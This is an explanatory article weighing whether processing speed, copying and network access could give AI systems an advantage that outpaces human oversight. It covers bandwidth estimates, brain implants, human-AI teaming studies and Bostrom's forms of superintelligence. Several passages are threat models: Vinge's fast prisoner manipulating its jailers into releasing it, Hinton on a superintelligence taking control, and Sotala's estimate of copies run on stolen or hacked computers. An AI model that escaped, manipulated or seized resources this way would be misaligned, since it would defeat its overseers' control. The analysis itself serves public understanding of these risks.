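# Whether speed and network access could give AI a superhuman advantage

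## What speed, connection and superhuman advantage mean

Computers carry out single operations far faster than people do, and networks let them share the results quickly. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that this speed and connection could give AI systems an advantage that people could not match, and leave people unable to supervise them. The worry is older than modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may not understand a fast machine's behaviour until long after it has finished its task. Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The question became practical in the 2020s, when companies began to sell AI agents, which pursue a task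 over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

### The argument in four steps

1. Connection and processing speed already amplify people. Someone with a phone and the internet can do things that no one could do unaided.
2. An autonomous AI system has more of both, and no slow human in the middle.
3. Its advantage over people therefore grows.
4. Decisions then happen faster than people can follow.

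People with very different views on AI have described modern humans as already superhuman in some sense. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, told a conference that everyone with an internet link is "already superhuman, and a cyborg", as Big Think reported. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of most talk of superintelligence, come close to agreeing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that modern humans differ from their distant ancestors mainly in knowledge and tools, and are in a sense superintelligent compared with them.

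The human bottleneck in step two is the time it takes a person to read a screen, think and type. In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk contrasts an AI system that communicates at terabits (trillions of bits) per second with a person who communicates at a few bits per second. He agrees that this bottleneck exists but thinks engineers can widen it with a direct link between brain and computer. If they can, people need not fall behind, so Musk disagrees with step three.

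Nick Bostrom and the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton are the main defenders of that step. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom says human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, more and faster thinking should bring more of whatever thinking produces. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton says large-scale digital computation is probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

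Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most areas of life call for neither fast reactions nor long high-speed calculation, so a faster system gains little there. They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with its help, so they think it should be compared with those people rather than with people working unaided. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves.

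Wiener defends the claim about decisions, as does Anders Sandberg in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the economics and ethics of faster computing. Sandberg calls the problem a "cybernetic gap", a difference in speed between a process and whatever is meant to control it. Neither argument requires a machine with superior intelligence. Wiener says that machines can outdo people at tasks without exceeding human intelligence in any way, and that this is enough to make human criticism arrive too late. Step four can therefore be true even if step three is false. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute step four on separate grounds. They argue that in the few jobs that demand superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

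Each step depends on the words "fast", "connected" or "superhuman", which each have several meanings. Evidence for a claim in one sense may not support it in another. The differences are easier to see with some knowledge of how the machines work.

### How a language model writes and an agent acts

Most current agents run on a language model, a program that continues text. The model handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned, and a large model has billions of them. To produce a reply, the program uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model writes any single reply in sequence, although its operator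 can run many replies at the same time.

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, such as a search query or a command to run a file, the program carries it out and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit set by its operator. The time an agent takes therefore includes both writing tokens and waiting for web pages, other programs or people.

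### "Fast"

Speed is relative. Sandberg points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change; a speed-up means that more events of one kind happen between events of another. AI speed is usually measured against a person doing the same work, and the result depends heavily on the kind of work.

Suppose an AI system takes ten seconds to answer a question and a person takes a minute. If an operator runs 1,000 copies of the system on 1,000 unrelated questions, all the answers arrive after ten seconds. The latency, the delay between a request and its response, is ten seconds. The throughput, the amount of work the system does per unit of time, is 100 answers a second. One person would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to answer the same questions, 6,000 times as long as the system.

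The advantage is smaller for a problem of 1,000 steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Debugging can work this way: a programmer fixes one fault, runs the program, and only then finds out what to fix next. Only one copy can work at a time, so the other 999 don't help. The system needs 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes, while the person again needs 16 hours and 40 minutes. With the same latency as before, the system is now only six times faster. Extra copies speed up parallel work, which can be split into parts that run at the same time, but a chain of dependent steps goes faster only if each step does. The speed at which a system gets through such a chain is called serial speed.

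Most real tasks combine work that can be split among processors with work that must be done in sequence. Sandberg describes this with *T*, the total amount of computation in a task, and *C*, the length of its critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If *C* grows more slowly than *T*, additional processors save time, but no number of them can finish the task in less time than *C* takes. His example of a task that splits well is summing 1,000 numbers. One processor needs 999 additions, but many processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. His example of a task that splits badly is the three-body problem, predicting the paths of three bodies that attract one another, because each position depends on the positions just before it. The critical path also explains Amdahl's law, the rule that the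 steps that are not sped up limit the total speed-up of a task.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one person, because they would mostly repeat each other's work.

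### "Connected"

The weakest sense of connection is the ability to look things up. A system that can only read web pages or databases gains information but changes nothing outside itself. A person with a phone has the same kind of access.

"Network access" usually covers both reading information and acting on other machines, which can obscure that an operator may grant one without the other. An agent that can send email, place orders, alter files or start programs on other computers can affect the world directly. How much it can do depends on which accounts and permissions it holds.

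Agents can also exchange messages, which lets them divide up a task and check one another's work. Messages between language models are usually text, like those between human colleagues. The sender has to write each message token by token, the receiver has to process it, and the receiver misses anything the sender leaves out.

Humans have no equivalent of sharing weights. Hinton describes thousands of identical digital agents that each study a different dataset and work out how their own weights should change. They all then adopt the average of those changes, so every copy benefits from what the others saw. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that this exchange transfers roughly a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections. A 1,000-word message stored as plain text contains about 50,000 bits. The method works only between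 copies of the same model, and only during training. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it, so two copies doing different jobs don't learn from each other in this way.

Bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a connection can carry, and it is independent of the delay before the first bit arrives. Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, so engineers can do little to reduce the delay but can still increase bandwidth a great deal. At that speed, a signal takes about 27 milliseconds to travel the 5,600 kilometres between London and New York.

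### "Superhuman advantage"

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom uses calculators and chess programs as examples of narrow superiority. He holds that deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans in all areas. A system can have a narrow advantage on many separate tasks and still be unable to do a job.

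An advantage across a whole field requires more than an advantage at one task. Arithmetic is a small part of accountancy. An accountant also has to find out what a client left off the books, decide how a rule applies to an unusual case and sign for the result. A system would be superhuman in accountancy if it did all of that work better than the best accountants.

A superhuman advantage can also extend across nearly all fields. A table in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* distinguishes two levels of broad ability. Full artificial general intelligence (AGI) would autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level. Superintelligence would far surpass people in all domains and outperform the collective expertise of humanity. The second standard is much harder to meet because it compares the system with whole professions and institutions.

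For other writers, a superhuman advantage means one large enough to prevail when people resist. Hinton, for example, says that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of advantage power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and distinguish it from capability, which is what a system is able to do. They argue that people can keep a very capable system from acquiring much power. Whether a system would prevail also depends on how many opponents it has, what they control, and whether they have AI systems of their own. A system could lead in nearly every field but lack the access it needs to use that lead. Wiener is concerned with a different case, in which a system that is mediocre in most fields does serious damage through one fast process that nobody stops in time.

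Bostrom sorts superintelligence into three forms by the source of its advantage, not its size. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage in which he says that, at 10,000 times human speed, such a mind would read a book in seconds, write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and see a dropped teacup take hours to reach the floor. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

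A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or group. Its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it has the weaknesses of parallel work: the task must be divisible, the members spend effort on communication, and the group cannot produce a single item as fast as a comparable fast mind could. Companies and governments, the nearest existing examples, tend to move more slowly than the people in them.

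*Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, takes its definition from Bostrom. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals. Running a dog's brain a thousand times faster, or connecting a thousand dogs, would not obviously enable them to follow a proof.

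The argument from speed and connection mainly concerns the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. Bostrom connects these to the quality form by distinguishing what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something better. The three forms differ in direct reach, since each suits different tasks, but he thinks they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually produce the others. On this view, a fast mind that lacked the insight to solve a problem could still get the answer by designing a mind that had it.

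## The view that connected people are already superhuman

In January 2017, on a conference panel that included Bostrom, Musk said that everyone with an internet link is already superhuman. Big Think quotes him as reasoning that anyone with such a link can reach millions of people instantly and has more power than the President of the United States had 30 years earlier. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence could in principle consist of people, but Musk's claim goes further because it applies to each person separately. His claim is mostly about access. Someone who can find the instructions for a task may still fail at it, and researchers have since run a laboratory trial with novices to see how much AI help changes that.

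### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk describes the mind as a set of layers. The limbic system, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, supplies drives such as hunger. The cortex, which does the planning, works out how to satisfy them. Phones, computers and watches make up a third layer, according to an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He says the two biological layers exchange information easily, but their link to the third is weak on output, because people take in a great deal through their eyes and can only answer by talking or moving their fingers. At the 2016 Code Conference, a technology event, he called people "output bound", according to Digital Trends.

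Musk has given several figures for how slowly people communicate. In Dubai in February 2017, according to Dezeen, he said that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people, speaking or typing, at 10 bits per second. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The ratio is 100 billion to one. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. In September 2026 he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.

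These numbers are compatible, since the first is a working rate, the second a daily average and the third a peak. Musk's arithmetic for the second is loose, because he counts a token as one bit. English is usually estimated to carry about one bit per character, which puts a token closer to four bits. His conclusion is still roughly right, because a person would need to speak or write 17,280 five-letter words in a day to average one bit per second. The average is low mainly because people spend so little of the day communicating.

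The computer figure of a trillion bits per second is harder to compare with the human one, because it is the capacity of a fast data link, while the human figure counts only information that a listener could not have predicted. Language agents that write to each other in text use far less than that capacity. Machines use that kind of capacity when they exchange weights, which is what Hinton compares with human communication.

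Musk's remedy is a direct link between brain and computer, which he recommends to people who want to stay relevant (Fortune, 2017). Neuralink's implants read the activity of neurons through fine electrodes. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicted rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years (by 2029). He would treat paralysis first, then give those patients faster communication than healthy people have, and offer implants to everyone else only after thousands of people had used them safely for years.

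He says that even a friendly AI system would find talking to people like talking to a tree, and that faster communication would improve alignment, the match between what AI systems do and what people want. He also wants the implants to be widespread, because a small group with sole access could become dictators. People would still be what he calls a "source of will", with machines working to satisfy their basic drives.

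Musk himself mentions two difficulties. A person who sends ideas faster needs a listener who can absorb them faster, so both would need implants. Having to put a thought into a few words may also improve it, since the speaker must pick out what is essential.

### Symbiosis and the extended mind

The hope of a close partnership between people and machines is much older than Neuralink. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces it back 60 years. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described it in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had recorded how he spent his working day and found that he used about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. In one case he spent hours putting data from different experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see the answer. He proposed that people should set the goals, frame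 the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work.

Licklider had already noticed that the human would be the slower partner. A large computer of his day was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person, so he wanted it to divide its time among many. He also accepted that machines alone might eventually do most of the thinking. Until then, people and computers would work as partners, for a period he guessed might last 10 years or 500.

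Musk's third layer resembles a thesis that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook and looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. In their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, so part of his mind is outside his head.

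Clark and Chalmers do not count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and trusts what he reads without checking. Each entry is also there because he once consciously accepted it, although they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

By these conditions, a phone's calendar or contact list plausibly counts as part of its owner's mind. The web as a whole is a weak candidate, because most of its pages are new to the person who finds them and deserve checking. The same applies to an AI system's answers. A user who accepted them as automatically as Otto accepts his notes would meet the third condition, but would also accept the system's mistakes.

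Even where the thesis holds, it does not solve Musk's problem of slow communication between people and their devices. Otto's notebook may be part of his mind, but finding and reading the right page still takes him longer than remembering would. Similarly, a person counted together with their phone is more capable, but does not read or type any faster.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue against Musk's assumption that people have more to say than their mouths and fingers can deliver. They estimate how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time and convert that number to bits. The game of Twenty Questions roughly illustrates the method. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a player who thinks of an item in a few seconds has made a 20-bit choice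 at 10 bits per second or less.

Typing gives a more exact figure. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists also rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

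Slow fingers could explain that result, so Zheng and Meister look for tasks that separate perception from movement. One is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, or 65 bits. In a world-record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which gives 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between looking and moving. If the hands were the bottleneck, moving should take much longer than looking.

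The other activities in their survey fall in a similar range:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

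Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain discards all but about one part in 100 million of this information between the eye and action, and they say nobody has explained why.

Zheng and Meister place the narrowing in deliberate thought, which seems to run one step at a time, whereas the parts of the brain that handle sight and sound work on many signals in parallel. A person with two competing tasks has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. A faster connection to the outside would therefore have no more information to carry. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They call the belief that the brain has more to send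 "the Musk illusion". Someone who could think any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second feels able to think all of them at once.

The implant company Paradromics has a commercial interest in a different answer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, its chief executive, Matt Angle, estimates that speech carries about 40 bits per second and human behaviour in general 10 to 50. Zheng and Meister's table also lists the 40-bit figure for speech, but in their text they estimate that narration at 160 words a minute carries only 13 bits per second. Much of the difference comes from the method. The higher figure is from a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who allowed for how well each syllable predicts the next. The lower one uses Shannon's estimate, which also allows for what a reader can guess from a longer run of text and so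 counts fewer bits.

The table partly supports Musk's emphasis on output. People read English three or four times as fast as they type it, so they can probably take in somewhat more than they give out. But that difference is small compared with the gap between people and computers. Even at 40 bits per second, a person would be 25 billion times slower than Musk's computer, which communicates at a trillion bits per second.

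Angle accepts most of this, which carries some weight because he sells brain implants. He says that a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959 could carry everything a person wants to do, and that today's implants are fast enough if all that matters is completing tasks. His case for faster ones rests on experience and control. A blind person who wants to see their children's faces will not be satisfied with a spoken description, and a paralysed person may want to move a robotic arm themselves instead of telling it what to do. He adds that a device has to record the brain in fine detail even to extract a slow message, much as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. These are good reasons to build better implants, but none is evidence that an implant would let a person keep up with a machine.

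### What brain implants have achieved

The fastest brain implants of 2025 and 2026 have matched some ordinary human rates of communication but have not clearly passed the fastest human rates. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a computer converted the activity there into likely speech sounds, which a language model turned into words. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, held a full-time job and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute.

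By Zheng and Meister's method, 56 words a minute is about 4.7 bits per second. The true rate was a little lower, because the system got only 53 per cent of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. When he copied sentences from a screen, the system's word accuracy fell from more than 99 per cent at 30.6 words a minute to 96.5 per cent at 49.7.

Earlier speech implants were faster but made many more mistakes. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists records of 78 and 62 words a minute, compared with 36 for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation. Both systems got about one word in four wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Mass General Brigham reported that an implant that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per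 cent of words wrong. That rate is under 2 bits per second.

The highest figure for a person comes from moving a cursor. In these tests, the user selects targets on a grid, and the rate rises with the number of possible targets and the speed of correct selections. The man in Card and colleagues' study managed 2.9 bits per second. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32, according to Jin's Russian technology news report, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). The company says this is faster than most people with full use of their hands can manage. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which also relays Neuralink's figures, puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second. These are the company's own numbers, and selecting targets on a grid is a different skill from composing a sentence.

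Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device. That benchmark measures how much information the device collects from the brain, so it doesn't show that anyone can deliberately send 200 bits per second.

Neuralink's record is close to what Zheng and Meister predicted, and a megabit per second is about 88,000 times faster. But the record is weak evidence for their theory, because present implants mostly decode attempted movements of the hand or mouth and so may be subject to the same limits as those movements. A device that read more abstract plans would better test whether thought itself is the slow part.

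### People with AI against AI alone

A slow output rate need not limit a person much if a few words are enough to direct a powerful tool. Zheng and Meister make this point about paralysed patients, who could control a robotic exoskeleton with short spoken commands while the robot handled the details. A connected person's advantage would then depend on what they add to the work.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have twice pooled experiments on people working with AI. Their 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that did not generate text. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports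 that the result depended on which partner was stronger. The combination beat both when the person was stronger (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one judgement task cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Far fewer experiments also tested the AI alone. In the 171 comparisons from those experiments, people with AI scored 0.35 standard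 deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

The second number is uncertain for several reasons. Results varied widely between experiments, and the experimenters who tested the AI alone may have picked tasks that suited it. The better partner is also easier to identify after the test than before it, and taking the higher of the two measured scores favours whichever partner got lucky, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the strongest models of 2026 are probably rare in the sample.

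*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three ways people spoil a good AI system's work: they reject correct advice they do not understand, accept wrong advice because the source seems authoritative, and become less watchful after a run of good answers. In a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and their average performance did not improve. These are failures of judgement, which a faster link to the brain would not obviously fix.

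How the partners share the work seems to matter more. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is close to what Licklider proposed. This correlation comes from studies that differed in many other ways, so it does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. But it suggests that people may still contribute to tasks where checking each of the AI's answers would make the results worse.

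On tasks where AI is already stronger, then, the evidence supports the second step of the argument from speed and connection, that the system does better without a person in the middle. The experiments provide less evidence about speed, because they combine measures of accuracy, quality and time. But saving time is another reason for an operator to leave the person out. Suppose an AI system drafts a 10,000-word report in five minutes and the person responsible for it reads 250 words a minute. The job takes 45 minutes, 40 of them spent reading. A system ten times as fast would save only four and a half minutes, as Amdahl's law implies.

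The person could save more time by reading a sample, asking a second AI system for a summary, or not reading the report at all. They could still choose the goal, which takes few bits and which Musk expects people to keep doing. But a ten-word instruction determines very little of a 10,000-word report. The system fills in the rest, and someone who has not read the report does not know how.

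## The view that fast, copyable machines would outdo people

An AI system that doesn't have to wait for a person can work as fast as its hardware and software allow, and its operator can run as many copies as the hardware will hold. Bostrom expects digital minds to outdo people in both speed and ease of copying. Hinton emphasizes copying more, because identical copies can pool what they learn in a way that brains cannot.

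### Neurons and transistors

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the pages of *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom lists ten advantages of digital minds. He starts with the speed of their components. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while signals between digital components can travel at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second.

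Slow neurons limit how many dependent steps a brain can take. Bostrom estimates that a mental act lasting less than a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential operations, and possibly only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once, which works for recognising a face but not for long division, where each digit depends on the remainder before it. Bostrom says many of the most useful algorithms in computing are hard to run in parallel. He therefore expects that a mind combining the brain's pattern matching with fast sequential processing would do many kinds of thinking far more efficiently.

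Slow signals limit how large a brain can be. Suppose that a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a mind and back within 10 milliseconds. In the 5 milliseconds available each way, a nerve impulse covers 60 centimetres and light covers 1,500 kilometres. Bostrom concludes that an electronic mind could be about the size of a dwarf planet and still work as a single unit.

*On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's example of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which would see a dropped teacup fall for several hours and have time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before it landed. Bostrom's figure of several hours is too high, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter to such a mind.

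Bostrom uses 10,000 only as an illustration. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, derive the same number in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor is again ten million times faster than a neuron. They then suppose that a computer needs 1,000 consecutive switches to do the work of a single neural spike. Dividing ten million by 1,000 gives a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

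Yudkowsky and Soares think that 1,000 switches per spike is a high estimate. It would mean that a spike's strength had to be read a thousand times in a row, with each reading affecting the next and no way to shorten the process with fixed circuitry. But the machine's speed advantage depends on this number. If one spike took 100,000 switches in sequence, the machine would be 100 times faster than a person, and at ten million it would have no advantage.

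### From fast parts to fast thought

A mind can be much slower than its components, because one step of thought may take billions of operations. To produce one token, for example, a language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight it uses, though many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses a trillion weights, a processor that performed one operation per cycle at 2 gigahertz would need 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to do the two trillion operations for a single token. Actual systems take a small fraction of a second because their chips perform many thousands of operations at once. The brain also gets its speed from parallel work.

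Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the relevant count is the serial depth, which is the length of Sandberg's critical path, rather than the total number of operations. In a language model, the serial depth is far smaller than the total because the model passes each token through perhaps a hundred layers in succession but can do most of the arithmetic within a layer simultaneously. If each layer needs 200 dependent operations, the whole chain is 20,000 operations long, and a 2-gigahertz circuit built for the purpose could finish it in ten microseconds.

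The reply is correct, but it describes a machine that no one has built. Suppose a commercial system writes 100 tokens a second. Each token takes 10 milliseconds, a thousand times longer than the chain requires. Much of the extra time is spent moving weights from memory to the processors. A trillion weights at 16 bits each fill two trillion bytes, so a chip that reads eight trillion bytes a second needs a quarter of a second to read them all once. Operators reduce that time by dividing the model among many chips, but the chips must wait for one another's results. At 100 tokens a second, the system writes about 28 times as fast as a person talks at 160 words a minute, which is a large lead but far less than 10,000 times.

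Yudkowsky and Soares offer their number as an illustration of one aspect of what is physically possible, not as a forecast. They say it covers only the information a spike passes on and leaves out the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. Scientists do not agree on how many transistors that computation would take, although Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if its serial depth were much more than a thousand. Their argument gives good reason to think that human thought runs far below the speed that physics allows, but much less reason to expect a particular speed from a particular machine, because someone still has to find the right software and build circuits that run it with so little waiting.

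Better hardware does not automatically supply that kind of speed. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, pointed out that computers were becoming more parallel instead of faster at sequential work. He gave Amdahl's law as a formula. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel on *n* processors, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

With *f* = 0.9, the speed-up is 9.9 with 1,000 processors and just under 10 with a million. The trend Sotala described has continued, and ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz.

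Extra processors may also give an advantage other than speed. Sotala suggests that they could give a mind something like a larger working memory, so that it could follow more trains of thought and consider more in each decision. Bostrom estimates that human working memory holds only four or five items at a time. A mind that held thousands might not reach its first conclusion any sooner than a person, but it could notice connections that a person would miss.

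### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed could substitute for insight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than extra speed. Bostrom later drew the same distinction between speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence.

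Chess provides a modest test of how much extra thinking time helps people. A grandmaster who plays 30 amateurs at once still wins nearly every game, even though each amateur has about 30 times as long to think about a move. The extra time lets the amateurs examine more moves, but they often misjudge the resulting positions.

Vinge still thought a fast mind could be dangerous. Just before the passage about the dog, he asked the reader to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner, given years of their own time, would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release. He also allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

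Bostrom's speed superintelligence can by definition do whatever a human mind can do, so the dog objection doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise compare speeds for human-style thinking. The objection works better against a system that matches people in some respects and falls short in others. How much speed helps such a system depends on whether it sometimes succeeds. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99.3 per cent. If each attempt has no chance of working, making more of them doesn't help. The system also needs a reliable way to recognise a successful attempt, such as a test that a computer program must pass.

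Defenders of the speed argument also say that small leads accumulate. Sotala calculates that a mind running only 10 per cent faster than another gains more than an extra month of thinking each year, and would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. That condition is demanding, because it excludes any slower mind that has better information, more money or control of the faster mind's electricity supply.

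Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that was much better than people in only one or two respects might gain a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other peoples without having different brains. This example shows that one group can overpower another of the same intelligence. It is weak evidence about the value of thinking faster, because the Spanish in Mexico also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents.

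A fast mind could also work on becoming faster. In the "speed explosion" that Sotala describes, digital researchers design quicker computers, move onto them, and design the next generation sooner. If the first generation takes two years and each new one doubles the researchers' speed, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Sotala adds that the process would stop at the first bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. A speed explosion also requires hardware that makes each researcher think faster. Chips that ran more researchers at the old speed would speed up only the design work that could be divided among them.

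### A clan of copies

An operator who cannot make a system faster can still run more copies of it. Bostrom lists copying among the advantages of software. A copied program has all of the original's knowledge from the start, whereas a human child is born helpless and with none of what its parents learned. Sotala notes that raising a child in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years when he wrote, and that the child needed two or three decades to become productive. A digital worker, by comparison, costs only the hardware that runs it.

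Hardware is therefore the limit on numbers. A company gains from another copy until the copy earns no more than its hardware costs, a point Sotala takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Sotala also estimates how many copies a digital mind could run on stolen computers. His figures are as follows:

- The largest network of hacked machines in the studies he cites had 350,000 computers.
- Folding@home, a project that ran on 290,000 volunteers' computers, performed about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.
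- A personal computer of the future might be 100 times as powerful.
- One mind might need 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second.

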